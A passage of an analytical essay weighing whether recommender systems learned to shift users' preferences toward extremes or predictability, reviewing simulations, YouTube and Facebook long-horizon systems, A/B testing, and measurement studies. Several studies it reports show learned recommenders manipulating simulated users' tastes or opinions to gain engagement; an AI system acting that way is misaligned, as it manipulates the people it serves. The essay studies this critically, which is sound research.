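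Krueger and colleagues emphasize that they built these shifts into the news site, and that their finding concerns how much the outer loop added to them. The outer loop increased the shifts only among systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Among less accurate systems, those trained with the outer loop caused less change than those trained without it, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can use the opportunity to cause such shifts.

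They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that changed one copy would not be there to benefit. This largely worked in the two simple tests but failed on the news site.

### Narrowing without planning

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when clicking on an item strengthens the user's interest in it. They represent that interest as a number, m, and the chance of a click as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Each click raises m by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. A user who already likes an item will therefore usually click on it and come to like it more, while one who dislikes it will usually ignore it and come to dislike it more.

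Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually grows without limit in a positive or negative direction. The chance of a click then approaches 100% or 0%, so the user becomes extreme and entirely predictable about that item. In their model, the recommender affects only how fast this happens. It happens even if the system picks items at random from a fixed stock, though slowly.

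Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders that each showed a simulated user five items at a time. The user's interests narrowed fastest with a recommender that always picked the items whose appeal grew most with exposure. They narrowed second fastest with one that was given the user's exact current interests and showed the top five items. Narrowing was slower with two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while trying out alternatives, and slowest with random selection. The recommender in second place doesn't plan ahead, so accurate matching was enough to speed up the narrowing. The researchers suggest continually adding new items, so that the system need not show any one of them too often.

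Users' behavior can also narrow while their tastes stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. These users knew fairly well what they would enjoy, but they were also more likely to choose items near the top of the list. When the system was repeatedly retrained on choices that its own rankings had influenced, users behaved more alike without enjoying their choices correspondingly more. The users who got less out of the system tended to be those whose behavior had become more like other people's.

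Someone who saw only the click records could easily conclude that these users' tastes had converged. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a related result from an offline simulation, in which several algorithms increasingly favored items that were already popular. The recorded profiles of different groups of users grew more alike, and the bias toward popular items grew more for women, who were a minority in the data.

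### Changing the assumptions about users

One test of a result from simulated users is whether it holds for a different kind of simulated user. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) compared three fixed ways of filling a feed: with similar opinions, with opinions at a preferred distance from the user's own (the "controversy" feed), or without regard to opinion. These feeds don't learn, so the model concerns how people respond to them and can't show what a recommender would discover.

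When Araújo assumed that people move toward opinions fairly close to their own and ignore the rest, the neutral feed reduced fragmentation and the similarity feed preserved echo chambers. The ranking of the feeds reversed when Araújo added the assumption that very distant opinions repel people. On a scale from −1 to 1, opinions then ended an average of about 1.00 from the center with the neutral feed, 0.95 with the controversy feed and 0.79 with the similarity feed.

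Once people have split into two hostile camps, the camps move apart at a speed proportional to the share of the feed that comes from the other side. With the camps at −0.5 and 0.5, that share is 50% for the neutral feed, over 99% for the controversy feed and under 2% for the similarity feed. The controversy feed separates people fastest at first, but the separation almost stops near the ends of the scale, because the camps are then farther apart than the distance the feed is set to favor.

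According to Araújo, the evidence that distant opinions repel people is mixed. Some studies that follow social networks over time support the idea, but controlled laboratory experiments have found little sign of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans relied on a similar assumption. If right-wing articles instead made their simulated left-wing users less partisan, the second phase of the learned strategy would lose clicks immediately and lose more later.

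*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models compulsive use instead of opinion. Its simulated users act partly from habit and partly by planning ahead. When the recommender maximized engagement, most users for whom the bulk of the content was addictive developed addiction-like behavior, while those for whom it was mostly not addictive gradually left the platform. Livella and colleagues report that training a second component to discourage long sessions reduced the addiction-like behavior without sacrificing engagement. The limitations they list include synthetic data and simplified users.

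The 2026 models vary the assumptions about users but still set them by hand. Carroll and colleagues had already tried to avoid a handwritten rule for how preferences change. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of what their simulated users had been shown and had chosen, without giving it the rule. They then trained a penalized long-horizon system entirely on this network instead of on the simulated users. When they tested the system on the original simulated users, it scored a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized one.

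The stand-in network ranked the systems correctly but underestimated the damage, giving the unpenalized long-horizon system in the table a total of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A platform could train the same kind of network on its own logs to learn how people change from real behavior. The platform would still have to assume how preferences lead to choices, and it could check the network's predictions only against what people clicked, since nobody can observe preferences directly.

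## Could the recommenders in use have learned to do this?

For a real recommender to have learned what the simulated ones learned, its score had to count engagement after the user changed. Its inputs also had to separate users with different opinions, at least roughly, and it had to be running before Russell's book came out in 2019. Platforms had plenty of data that could reveal opinions. But their main rankers scored each item on the immediate response to it, so they weren't rewarded for giving up clicks now to get more later. YouTube and Facebook were using long-horizon systems in narrower roles by late 2018, but the papers that describe them don't measure whether anyone's preferences shifted.

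### What the main rankers maximized

Russell writes about click-through, but YouTube stopped optimizing for it in 2012. Arvind Narayanan, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that optimizing for click-through had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, so YouTube switched to expected watch time. An ignored recommendation counts as zero minutes, and a video abandoned after a minute counts as one. If 10% of users would click on a video and those users would watch it for 2 minutes on average, it scores 0.2 minutes. A video that only 4% would click on, but would watch for 10 minutes on average, scores 0.4 minutes and ranks higher.

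Ranking by watch time made misleading thumbnails less profitable, but it didn't do much to extend the period over which the recommender optimized, because the score for a recommendation was complete once the video ended. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019), by researchers at Google and YouTube, describes YouTube's ranker at the time as myopic, meaning that it optimized only for the immediate response. The paper puts the neural-network design that YouTube published in 2016 in the same category. In a 2019 workshop program, Netflix researchers similarly wrote that many personalization algorithms in the industry were optimizing for short-term rewards such as clicks or plays.

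Facebook and Twitter ranked posts by a weighted combination of predicted user actions, such as likes and replies. Facebook changed its weights in 2018, but it still predicted responses to each individual post. The ranking code that Twitter released in 2023 has the same structure, though the weights may have been different in the years Russell describes.

Companies care whether people come back next month. Narayanan says they optimize for engagement because they have no good way to connect one choice of post to such a distant result, whereas they get immediate feedback on engagement from every post. Zach Groff based his objection to Russell on much the same difficulty.

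Lack of data was less of an obstacle. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. He notes that an algorithm can work out age, gender and race from such records without anyone intending it to. Viewing habits presumably reveal political opinions too, at least for people who watch political videos. Even so, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, which Narayanan attributes to people not being that predictable.

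### YouTube's long-horizon systems

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning system that YouTube was already using as a candidate generator, which picks videos for a shortlist. The system summarized each user's history in a list of numbers that it updated as she watched, and gave every available video a probability of being recommended to her.

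REINFORCE, the training method, raises the probability of recommendations that were followed by a high total reward, counted here over the next 4 to 10 hours. If a video led to an evening of further viewing, that viewing could count toward the video's total along with its own watch time. The total would therefore include any extra viewing that night caused by a change in the user's taste, but not extra viewing months later.

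Several features of YouTube's system made it hard for it to learn a strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender showed people articles they seldom clicked to polarize them. YouTube's system learned only from recommendations that earned an immediate reward, and an unclicked video earned none. Chen and colleagues assumed that users hardly notice the videos they don't click, so the system also left those videos out of its summary of the user and couldn't detect whether an ignored video had changed someone.

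The system was also one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked their suggestions before users saw them. If that model was the myopic ranker that Ie and colleagues describe, it ranked videos by expected immediate engagement, even those chosen for their later benefits. This would have prevented many of the sacrifices of immediate engagement that Russell's account requires.

A further limit comes from the data. The system learned from logs of what users did under earlier recommenders, so it needed to correct for the fact that those recommenders made different choices. It did this by weighting each example by

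probability that the new system picks this video / probability that the old ones picked it

A full correction would multiply such ratios over all the later recommendations too, but the product can become enormous and make learning unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore corrected only for the current choice. In effect, the system scored a video by what users went on to watch when the old recommenders chose the rest. Making someone partisan would add little to a video's score if those recommenders then showed her cooking videos. But this may not have protected users much, since recommenders generally do show people more videos like the ones they have just watched.

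The published tests don't show whether looking ahead helped, because both versions in each test used the same reward, so no test compared a long horizon with a short one. In one test, correcting for old data nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most-suggested videos but didn't significantly change viewing time. In another, also correcting for the fact that users see many videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%.

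Ie and colleagues did make that comparison in a study published in June 2019. For three weeks, they gave a small share of YouTube's users a homepage ranked partly by long-term value. They kept the existing ranker's inputs and network design but replaced its estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of total engagement over an undisclosed number of days.

The system learned this total by adding the engagement from a clicked video to the expected value of the user's next homepage. Suppose she watches a video for 5 minutes. On her next visit she sees two videos, with long-term values of 10 and 5 minutes, and the system expects 60% of her clicks to go to the first and 40% to the second. Ignoring discounting, the first visit's video is worth

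5 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 13 minutes

Users with the long-horizon ranker spent significantly more time per session than those with the ordinary one. This is the best evidence from a real platform that planning ahead increases engagement, but it doesn't show why. The ranker may have found more satisfying videos, helped users discover channels, or changed what they wanted.

In the simulation that Ie and colleagues ran before the live test, users became more or less interested in a topic after reading about it, and some topics had better documents than others. The researchers note that a recommender could gain by nudging users toward the better topics, even if this lowered engagement at first. Average engagement per session was 159.2 with random recommendations, 166.3 with a myopic system and 174.6 with the best long-horizon one. They attribute the improvement to higher-quality documents, which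 kept users around longer, but don't report how far users' interests moved. So a recommender in this simulation could raise engagement by shifting users' preferences, but Google's researchers had built in that possibility, and the shift they had in mind was toward better topics.

### Facebook's notifications

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) reports that, for certain types of notification, this replaced an older system that predicted clicks and other interactions. The new system chose whether to send or drop each candidate notification. It got a reward for the person's later activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. It sent a notification only if the estimated long-term value of sending it was sufficiently higher than that of dropping it.

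This system took the later effects of its choices into account, and it retrained every day on data from the people it was affecting. It could have learned that a notification today makes someone more likely to open the app next week, which might amount to building a habit. But it could do little to change anyone's politics, because it didn't choose the posts in the feed. Gauci and colleagues say its inputs described the person and the notification, but they don't specify whether those inputs included anything that would reveal the person's opinions.

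Their software has a check that comes close to the condition for a control incentive. Before engineers train a system, the software checks whether the system's actions change any recorded feature of the situation that also predicts reward. If there is no such feature, planning ahead has no advantage and a simpler method will do. The number of notifications someone has received this week might qualify, so the feature need not be an opinion.

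| System | Date of the evidence | How far ahead it looked | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's main ranker | 2012–2019 | The next video | Ordered the recommendations |
| Facebook's notification system | November 2018 | Long term, exact period undisclosed | Sent or dropped certain notifications |
| YouTube's REINFORCE system | December 2018 | 4–10 hours | One of many sources of candidates |
| YouTube's long-term-value ranker | June 2019 | An undisclosed number of days | Three-week test on a small share of users |
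| Twitter's ranker | 2023 | The response to the post | Ordered the feed |

The papers don't report when the two systems in regular use were launched, so the systems could be older than these dates. But nothing in the papers suggests that, before 2019, a long-horizon system was choosing most of what people saw.

### Selection by testing

Even without a long-horizon model, a company can end up changing its users by keeping whichever versions of its recommender do best in A/B tests. This testing is a second optimizer, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, except that staff choose what to try and what to keep.

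Suppose a new version favors videos that are an acquired taste. On the first day it reduces watch time by 0.5%, but as users come to like the videos, the effect improves by 0.1 percentage points a day. Over a seven-day test, watch time is down by an average of 0.2%, and staff drop the new version. Over 21 days it is up by an average of 0.5%, and they keep it. In an 11-day test, the average change would be zero. Both versions may be entirely myopic, and the staff needn't know that anyone's tastes have changed, only that the new version did better.

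Tests on large platforms can detect very small effects. If users engage with 1% of recommendations, a company needs about 163,000 recommendations in each group to detect a rise to 1.1% reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level, treating recommendations as independent). A platform with a billion users collects that much data quickly, but not from any single user. Chen and colleagues detected a 0.07% increase in viewing time in one of their tests. They also describe a series of improvements in which each new version served as the baseline and supplied the training data for the next test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains from such a series can't simply be added up.

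A test can only select for effects that appear before it ends. The tests in Chen and colleagues' paper ran for several days, and those in Ie and colleagues' ran for three weeks. A version that lost engagement for two months before changes in users made up for it would fail tests of either length. A version that did well from the first day and also hardened people's politics over the following year would pass, but not because of the hardening. Testing is also less precise than a model that plans for each user, because it can only choose among the versions that staff have built.

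Rising engagement during a test also doesn't prove that users are changing. Facebook's new notification system at first performed as well as the one it replaced, then outperformed it over several days. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to the system retraining on data from its own decisions, so the software may have improved without users changing.

Companies have tried to aim at retention more directly. A 2022 paper listed on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page is about finding surrogates for long-term user experience, meaning users returning to the platform. A surrogate is something a company can measure sooner that stands in for the later outcome. According to the paper, returns are much harder to optimize for than short-term engagement, because they are sparse and the signal is weak compared with the noise. Rewarding a myopic ranker for surrogates would favor items that tend to bring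 people back, although the ranker would still optimize only for the next response.

### Recommenders built on language models

Newer systems represent a user's tastes better, but that doesn't necessarily give them a longer horizon. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024) recasts the main recommendation tasks as generating a sequence, which is how language models produce text. According to Tandon's talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (2025), engineers at YouTube adapted Google's language model Gemini to recommend videos. At the time of the talk, the adapted model was already suggesting candidate videos to users, but its use for ranking was still experimental.

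The engineers first convert each video into a short code, so that videos on similar subjects have similar codes. They then train the model to predict a video hidden from a user's watch history. The recommender can also take in the user's age, gender, location, comments and subscriptions, as well as the last hundred videos they watched and how deeply they engaged with them. In one demonstration, the model matched videos to the people likely to enjoy them, such as Wimbledon highlights to tennis fans. It could presumably match political videos to their audiences too.

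Training the model to fill gaps in a viewing record rewards it for predicting what people watched. This stage of training doesn't reward it for changing what they watch next, although earlier recommenders influenced the viewing in those records. Tandon gave no figures for how much the new model improved recommendations and didn't mention any effect on preferences.

X (formerly Twitter) published a new version of its ranking code in January 2026. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now predicts how a user will respond to each post from the user's recent actions. Each post's score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions.

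Researchers also continue to work on longer horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Chen and colleagues' method, but corrects for differences between the old and new recommenders over several steps instead of one. Such a system could give better credit to a series of recommendations that is effective only as a whole, though it optimizes engagement within a session, not over months. It still learns from logs that other recommenders produced and cannot try out a strategy on users as it trains.

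## How would one tell that users became more predictable or more extreme?

Even if platforms' recommenders could have learned to change people, showing that people did change requires separate evidence. Both halves of Russell's claim are hard to measure. Someone's feed can become more extreme without her opinions becoming more extreme, and a platform can get better at predicting her clicks even if she hasn't changed.

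### What became more extreme?

Some researchers who study radicalization measure recommendations, while others measure viewing, subscriptions or opinions, and a rise in one doesn't imply a rise in the others. A woman's YouTube homepage might fill up with far-right videos that she never clicks on. She might watch a few out of curiosity, or subscribe to a far-right channel because she is a journalist. She might also pick up far-right views from her brother and leave no trace of them on YouTube.

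Recommendations are the easiest to measure. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), a user study of a political news recommender, scores the top articles in each user's ranking before she reads anything and again at the end. The initial ranking is based on a questionnaire about her political stance and her interest in 11 topics. Her list could become much more partisan even if her answers to the questionnaire would stay the same.

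*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) used simulations to show that what a system recommends can differ greatly from what users watch. In one simulation, users followed the recommendations. For those who started with one far-right video in their history, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. In another, users chose among the recommendations according to how much they valued each item. They never chose extreme videos more often than their tastes would predict, and on average the recommender ended up giving such videos less prominence. Someone who recorded only the recommendations in the first simulation would have found a drift toward extremes that users with ordinary tastes wouldn't have followed.

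A subscription is a more deliberate choice than a click, but people also follow politicians they can't stand. Measuring opinions requires a survey, in which people place themselves on a left–right scale, answer questions about policy or rate the parties on a feeling thermometer. Respondents may misreport their views, and those who drop out before the last survey may be the ones who changed most.

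An average can also hide large changes among a few people. If 1% of users move from the middle of a 0-to-10 scale to the same end, the average moves by only 0.05 points, but anyone worried about political violence would care about that 1%. An experiment needs about 7,700 people in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share with extreme views (with 80% power at the 5% significance level).

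### Labels, and what happens when extreme content is rare

All of these measures except the survey depend on political labels for videos, channels or accounts. The simplest method is to have people watch a sample and label it. Researchers can then train software on those examples to label the rest from titles or transcripts. They can also score a channel by its audience. If 80% of the people who share its videos are conservatives and 20% are liberals, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on a scale from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative). Nobody has to judge the content, but a hunting channel could get the same score as a channel calling for a coup, because the score doesn't measure how extreme the videos are.

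Researchers can score users by what they watch or whom they follow, but this risks circularity. If a user's score is the average score of the videos she watched, a feed with more partisan videos will make her score more partisan once she clicks on some of them, whatever she thinks of them.

Readers may also disagree with the labels. In a click experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), participants rated where the article they had clicked fell on the political spectrum. They broadly agreed with the researchers' labels, but they often rated extreme articles as moderate, and less often the reverse. Some clicks that count as extreme therefore came from people who thought the article was moderate. There is also no neutral authority on where harmful content begins. Knott and colleagues want communities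 in each country to lead in defining it, with most weight given to those who suffer the most harm. That would make results harder to compare between countries.

Small labelling errors matter a great deal when extreme content is rare. Take 10,000 videos that a group of users watched, of which 1% are extreme. A classifier catches 90% of the extreme videos and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags

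0.90 × 100 + 0.02 × 9,900 = 90 + 198 = 288 videos

so 2.9% of the viewing looks extreme, and more than two thirds of the flagged videos aren't.

Suppose two similar groups now get different feeds. One feed doubles the share of extreme videos to 2%. The classifier correctly flags 180 videos and wrongly flags 196, for a total of 376, an increase of only 31%. The other feed leaves the share at 1% but favors angry videos about mainstream politics, so the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the videos that aren't extreme. It correctly flags 90 videos and wrongly flags 297, for a total of 387, an increase of 34%. The feed that left extreme viewing unchanged looks slightly worse than the one that doubled it.

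Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the original group, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. But researchers need to know the false-alarm rate precisely for each feed. If they assumed 2% when it was really 2.5%, they would estimate the share of extreme videos at about 1.6% when it was really 1%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 2% to within 0.2 percentage points, they would have to check about 19,000 non-extreme videos by hand.

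Labelling whole channels takes less work than labelling individual videos, but a mistake about one popular channel mislabels thousands of views. Rare categories also leave little data to analyze. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, marks some of its significance tests as suspiciously strong, probably because of very small samples in some ideological categories.

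### What each research design can answer

| Design | What researchers do | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link crawl | Run a program that follows recommendations from video to video, typically with no viewing history | Which videos does the system connect? | Whether people take those routes |
| Sock-puppet audit | Give automated accounts chosen viewing histories and record what the system recommends | How does a given history change the recommendations? | What people would do with them |
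| Browsing panel | Record the browsing of people who have agreed to it | What did people watch, and how did they get there? | What they would have watched with a different recommender |
| Randomized experiment | Give real users different feeds at random | How did one feed change these people, compared with another? | Effects of longer exposure, or on everybody at once |

A sock-puppet audit is also an experiment, but it varies the account's behavior and measures the recommendations, whereas Russell's claim is about how recommendations affect people.

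Studies with different designs can produce conflicting results without anyone having made a mistake. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers several YouTube studies, including an analysis of recommendations among 800 political channels and another of 310,000 users' browsing histories. Some of these studies found that recommendations pulled toward extremes, while others found that they pushed toward the mainstream. The simulations in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* suggest that one reason for the conflict is that automated accounts accept recommendations most people would ignore.

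Browsing panels record what real people did, but users choose how much to rely on recommendations. If people who rely on them heavily watch more extreme videos, the recommendations may have led them to those videos, or people who already liked such videos may accept more of YouTube's recommendations. Knowing that a viewer arrived from a search or another website helps a little in telling these explanations apart, though she may be searching for something she discovered through a recommendation last month.

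Randomized experiments avoid this problem, but outsiders can rarely run them on a closed platform because they can't change its ranking and often can't find out what it showed each user (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026, *Open Platform Field Experiments*). In a few cases, companies have worked with selected academics. Other researchers have used browser extensions that alter what volunteers see.

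### Why a forecast can improve

Measuring predictability also requires a score. A forecaster gives a probability that the user will click on an item, and the prediction loss measures how far that probability was from what happened. A common version, log loss, is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster gave a click an 80% chance, the loss is 0.32 bits when the user clicks and 2.32 bits when she doesn't.

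For a user who clicks with probability p, a constant forecast of q has an average loss of

−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q equals p, where it equals the entropy of her clicks. Any loss above that comes from errors in the forecast. If she clicks on 60% of what she sees but the system forecasts 80%, the loss is 1.12 bits. If engineers correct the forecast to 60%, the loss falls to 0.97 bits, although she hasn't changed. If they leave the forecast alone and she starts clicking on 80% of what she sees, the loss falls to 0.72 bits.

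More data can make a platform's forecasts more accurate, just as a better model can, because forecasts for a new user are poor and improve as her record grows. Accuracy could therefore rise for a decade while the platform's users became harder to predict.

How accurately a user's clicks can be forecast also depends on which items the feed shows. Suppose someone clicks on 90% of items about politics, 10% about sport and 50% about cooking. If the feed mixes the topics equally and the forecasts are as good as possible, her average loss is 0.65 bits. If the feed drops cooking, the loss falls by 27%, to 0.47 bits, even though her tastes haven't changed. Recommenders select which items to show, so a recommender's accuracy on its own feed is poor evidence that people have changed.

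### The upper limit on predictability

Researchers have also tried to estimate how predictable people are without relying on one particular forecaster. Song and colleagues developed a method for this in 2010, using people's movements between places. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to web browsing.

The method starts from the entropy rate, S, which measures how uncertain a person's next site is once one knows the patterns in their earlier visits. Consider someone who always alternates between her email and Facebook. If one knows only that she visits each equally often, her next visit is as uncertain as a coin toss, or 1 bit. Her entropy rate is zero, though, because the order of her visits makes the next one certain. Kulshrestha and colleagues estimate S with a compression algorithm, since a record full of repeated patterns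 compresses well.

For a person who visits N different sites, the upper limit on accuracy, Π, is the solution to

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

Here H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the best guess will be right. The other term is the uncertainty about which site she visits when the guess is wrong, assuming the other N − 1 sites are equally likely. With 100 sites, Π is about 91% if S is 1 bit and about 81% if S is 2 bits.

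This limit can be far too high. Suppose someone picks each next site by tossing a coin between two sites, and the pair depends on which site she is on now. Her entropy rate is 1 bit, so if she visits 100 different sites, the formula gives a limit of 91%. But no forecaster could be right more than half the time, because she has only two possible next sites and is equally likely to go to either.

Kulshrestha and colleagues used records of 2,148 German users' desktop browsing in October 2018. For the 1,455 users with enough data, the average limit on accuracy was 85% for predicting which site they would be on in the next minute. People often stay on one site for several minutes, which makes this easier to predict. For predicting the next different site, the average limit was about 60% or 70%, depending on how the researchers built the sequence of visits. Song and colleagues had found a limit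 of 93% for physical movement.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers divide the data. In the German study, longer time steps lowered the limit, while grouping pages into sites and sites into categories raised it. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, describes web research in which very short time steps also lowered the limit, because the data became too sparse. To compare two years, researchers would therefore need to record the data identically in both. The method also assumes that people's habits stay fairly stable while researchers record them. Kulshrestha and colleagues saw no drastic changes in their one month of data, and suggested studying several years.

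### Field evidence on diversity

In field studies, researchers have more often measured how varied people's choices are. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home screen suggested ten podcasts to each subscriber. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The other group got the podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

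Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. Among users who streamed at least one, the entropy of their listening across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalization. Holtz and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal, because personalization also drew in 36% more listeners, who may have had different habits. They therefore used age, gender and account age to identify people who would probably have streamed something in either group, and estimated the effect on them. Entropy fell by 0.07 for these people, about the same as in the raw comparison. Personalization narrowed individuals' listening but also made listeners less similar to one another.

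Listening also narrowed by 3.3% in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, such as search and the user's library. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations could affect preferences. It could also have happened because the shelf of suggestions disappeared once someone had played a podcast. Some users probably then went to search or their library for the next episode of a show they had found on the shelf.

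After the experiment, the two groups saw equal numbers of podcast suggestions, and Spotify later gave everyone the personalized version. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. That suggests that two weeks of personalization had no lasting effect on what people wanted to hear. The evidence is weak, though, because Spotify showed far fewer podcast suggestions in the following months, which could itself have reduced the differences.

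People's choices may also narrow over time without a recommender. GroupLens (2014), the research group behind the film site MovieLens, describes a study by Tien Nguyen and colleagues in which users' film choices grew more alike over time, but less so among users who took the site's recommendations. The researchers left out each person's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, then divided the rest into blocks of ten. They compared people who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who took none. Users sorted themselves into these groups, so those who took recommendations may already have been more adventurous.

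The effect on diversity also varies with the system and the user. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, reports that algorithmic and editorial recommendations may have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of listener. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left individual diversity the same or slightly higher but made users more alike.

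None of these results measures predictability. A person with varied tastes can be easy to forecast if they always play news podcasts on weekdays and comedy on Saturdays. Someone who plays only true crime but picks episodes at random has no variety by category, yet nobody could guess which episode comes next. In the German browsing data, people who visited more sites were less predictable, but the number of sites accounted for only about 5% of the variation in predictability (a correlation of −0.23). The average time per visit accounted for about 42%.

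### Are narrow or extreme users easier to predict?

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, came closer to testing Russell's premise, though with music. They call listeners who mostly play similar songs specialists and other listeners generalists. In a one-week experiment on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, they varied the ranking of songs in decade-themed playlists. One ranking put the most popular songs first, and another put the songs closest to the user's taste first.

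Ranking songs by taste instead of popularity raised the number streamed by 25.7% for specialists and 10.0% for generalists. It also raised the number skipped, by 2.9% for specialists and 4.7% for generalists. Knowing someone's taste seems more useful when that taste is narrow, as one would expect from Russell's account.

These gains are relative, however, and they don't show that specialists listen more or that their choices are easier to predict. If specialists went from 4 songs to 5 and generalists from 6 to 6.6, the gains would be about the same as in the experiment, but generalists would still play more songs. Anderson and colleagues randomized the ranking, not people's tastes, so their experiment can't show what would happen if someone's taste became narrower.

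Anderson and colleagues also found that, among tens of millions of subscribers active in July 2018, specialists were up to 25 percentage points more likely than equally active generalists to have left a year later. If narrow taste makes people leave, a recommender that optimizes over a long enough period would gain by broadening taste rather than narrowing it. They don't claim that narrow taste makes people leave, since a keen interest in music might lead people both to listen widely and to stay subscribed.

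The Spotify, MovieLens and German browsing studies didn't examine political views. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) does link clicks to opinions, but only in a mathematical model, where recommendations get more clicks from simulated users with more extreme opinions. In the click experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, real people tended to choose articles close to their own position, and more so when the researchers measured closeness by how participants perceived the articles' positions. But Russell's premise holds only if people with extreme views do this more reliably than moderates. This evidence leaves open whether politically extreme users are easier to predict.

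A careless test could easily make extreme users look more predictable just because of how it scores their politics. If researchers score users by their clicks, someone who clicks on ten right-wing articles looks extreme and predictable, while someone who clicks on five left-wing and five right-wing articles looks centrist and unpredictable. The researchers would do better to take political views from a survey and offer everyone the same menu of articles, with enough centrist ones for Russell's die-hard centrist to click on.

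### The common-menu test

A fuller version of the experiment that Zach Groff suggested would have four steps:

1. Survey everyone's political views, and record their responses to a random selection of items that is the same for all of them.
2. Assign half of them at random to a feed ranked for engagement and half to a chronological feed, for at least six months.
3. Repeat the survey, and offer both groups a new random menu, with the items in random order and from sources that neither group has seen.
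4. Train the same kind of model separately on each group's responses to this menu, using equal numbers of people and responses. Compare the two models' losses on responses held back from training, allowing for any difference at the start.

Because the models are trained equally and both groups choose from the same menu, a better model, more data or a narrower choice of items can't explain a difference in predictability between the groups. Using unfamiliar sources addresses Groff's point that finding a new channel isn't the same as a change in taste. If users' individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, 2,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference in average loss of about 0.018 bits.

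The researchers would need to look at more than the prediction loss, because users who have lost interest and ignore everything are also easy to predict. The table compares users who had engagement-ranked feeds with users who had chronological feeds.

| Loss on the common menu | Click rate | Political views | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | More extreme | The change that Russell describes |
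| Lower | Lower | The same | Users lost interest |
| The same | The same | More extreme | The feed changed opinions without making people more predictable |
| The same | The same | The same | Any improvement in the platform's own forecasts came from the model, the data or the menu |

Offering users another random menu two or three months later would show whether any change lasted, which is worth checking because the change on Spotify faded quickly. A large platform could do all this fairly easily, since designers already add some exploratory items to feeds. Outside researchers could try it on Bluesky, an open social network where they can supply their own feeds to real users. Condom-Tibau and colleagues warn that experimenters on such networks still have only partial control.

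Even the pattern in the top row wouldn't show whether the system changed people because doing so brought it more clicks. To test that, the experiment would need to use a long-horizon recommender for the original engagement feed and add another group whose feed came from a myopic one. If both feeds changed people equally, planning ahead would have made no difference. Russell's explanation would gain support if the long-horizon feed got fewer clicks than the myopic one at first, changed people more, and later gained more clicks than it had lost.

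## Does YouTube's recommender lead people to extreme videos?

Since 2019, YouTube's recommender has probably led few people to extreme videos who weren't already inclined to watch them. People who watch many such videos often subscribe to the channels or follow links from other websites, and they would see milder videos if they let the recommender choose. Its effect before 2019 is harder to judge because YouTube changed what it recommends that year, and outsiders can't rerun the old system. Those earlier years also shaped Russell's argument in *Human Compatible*.

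### The rabbit hole

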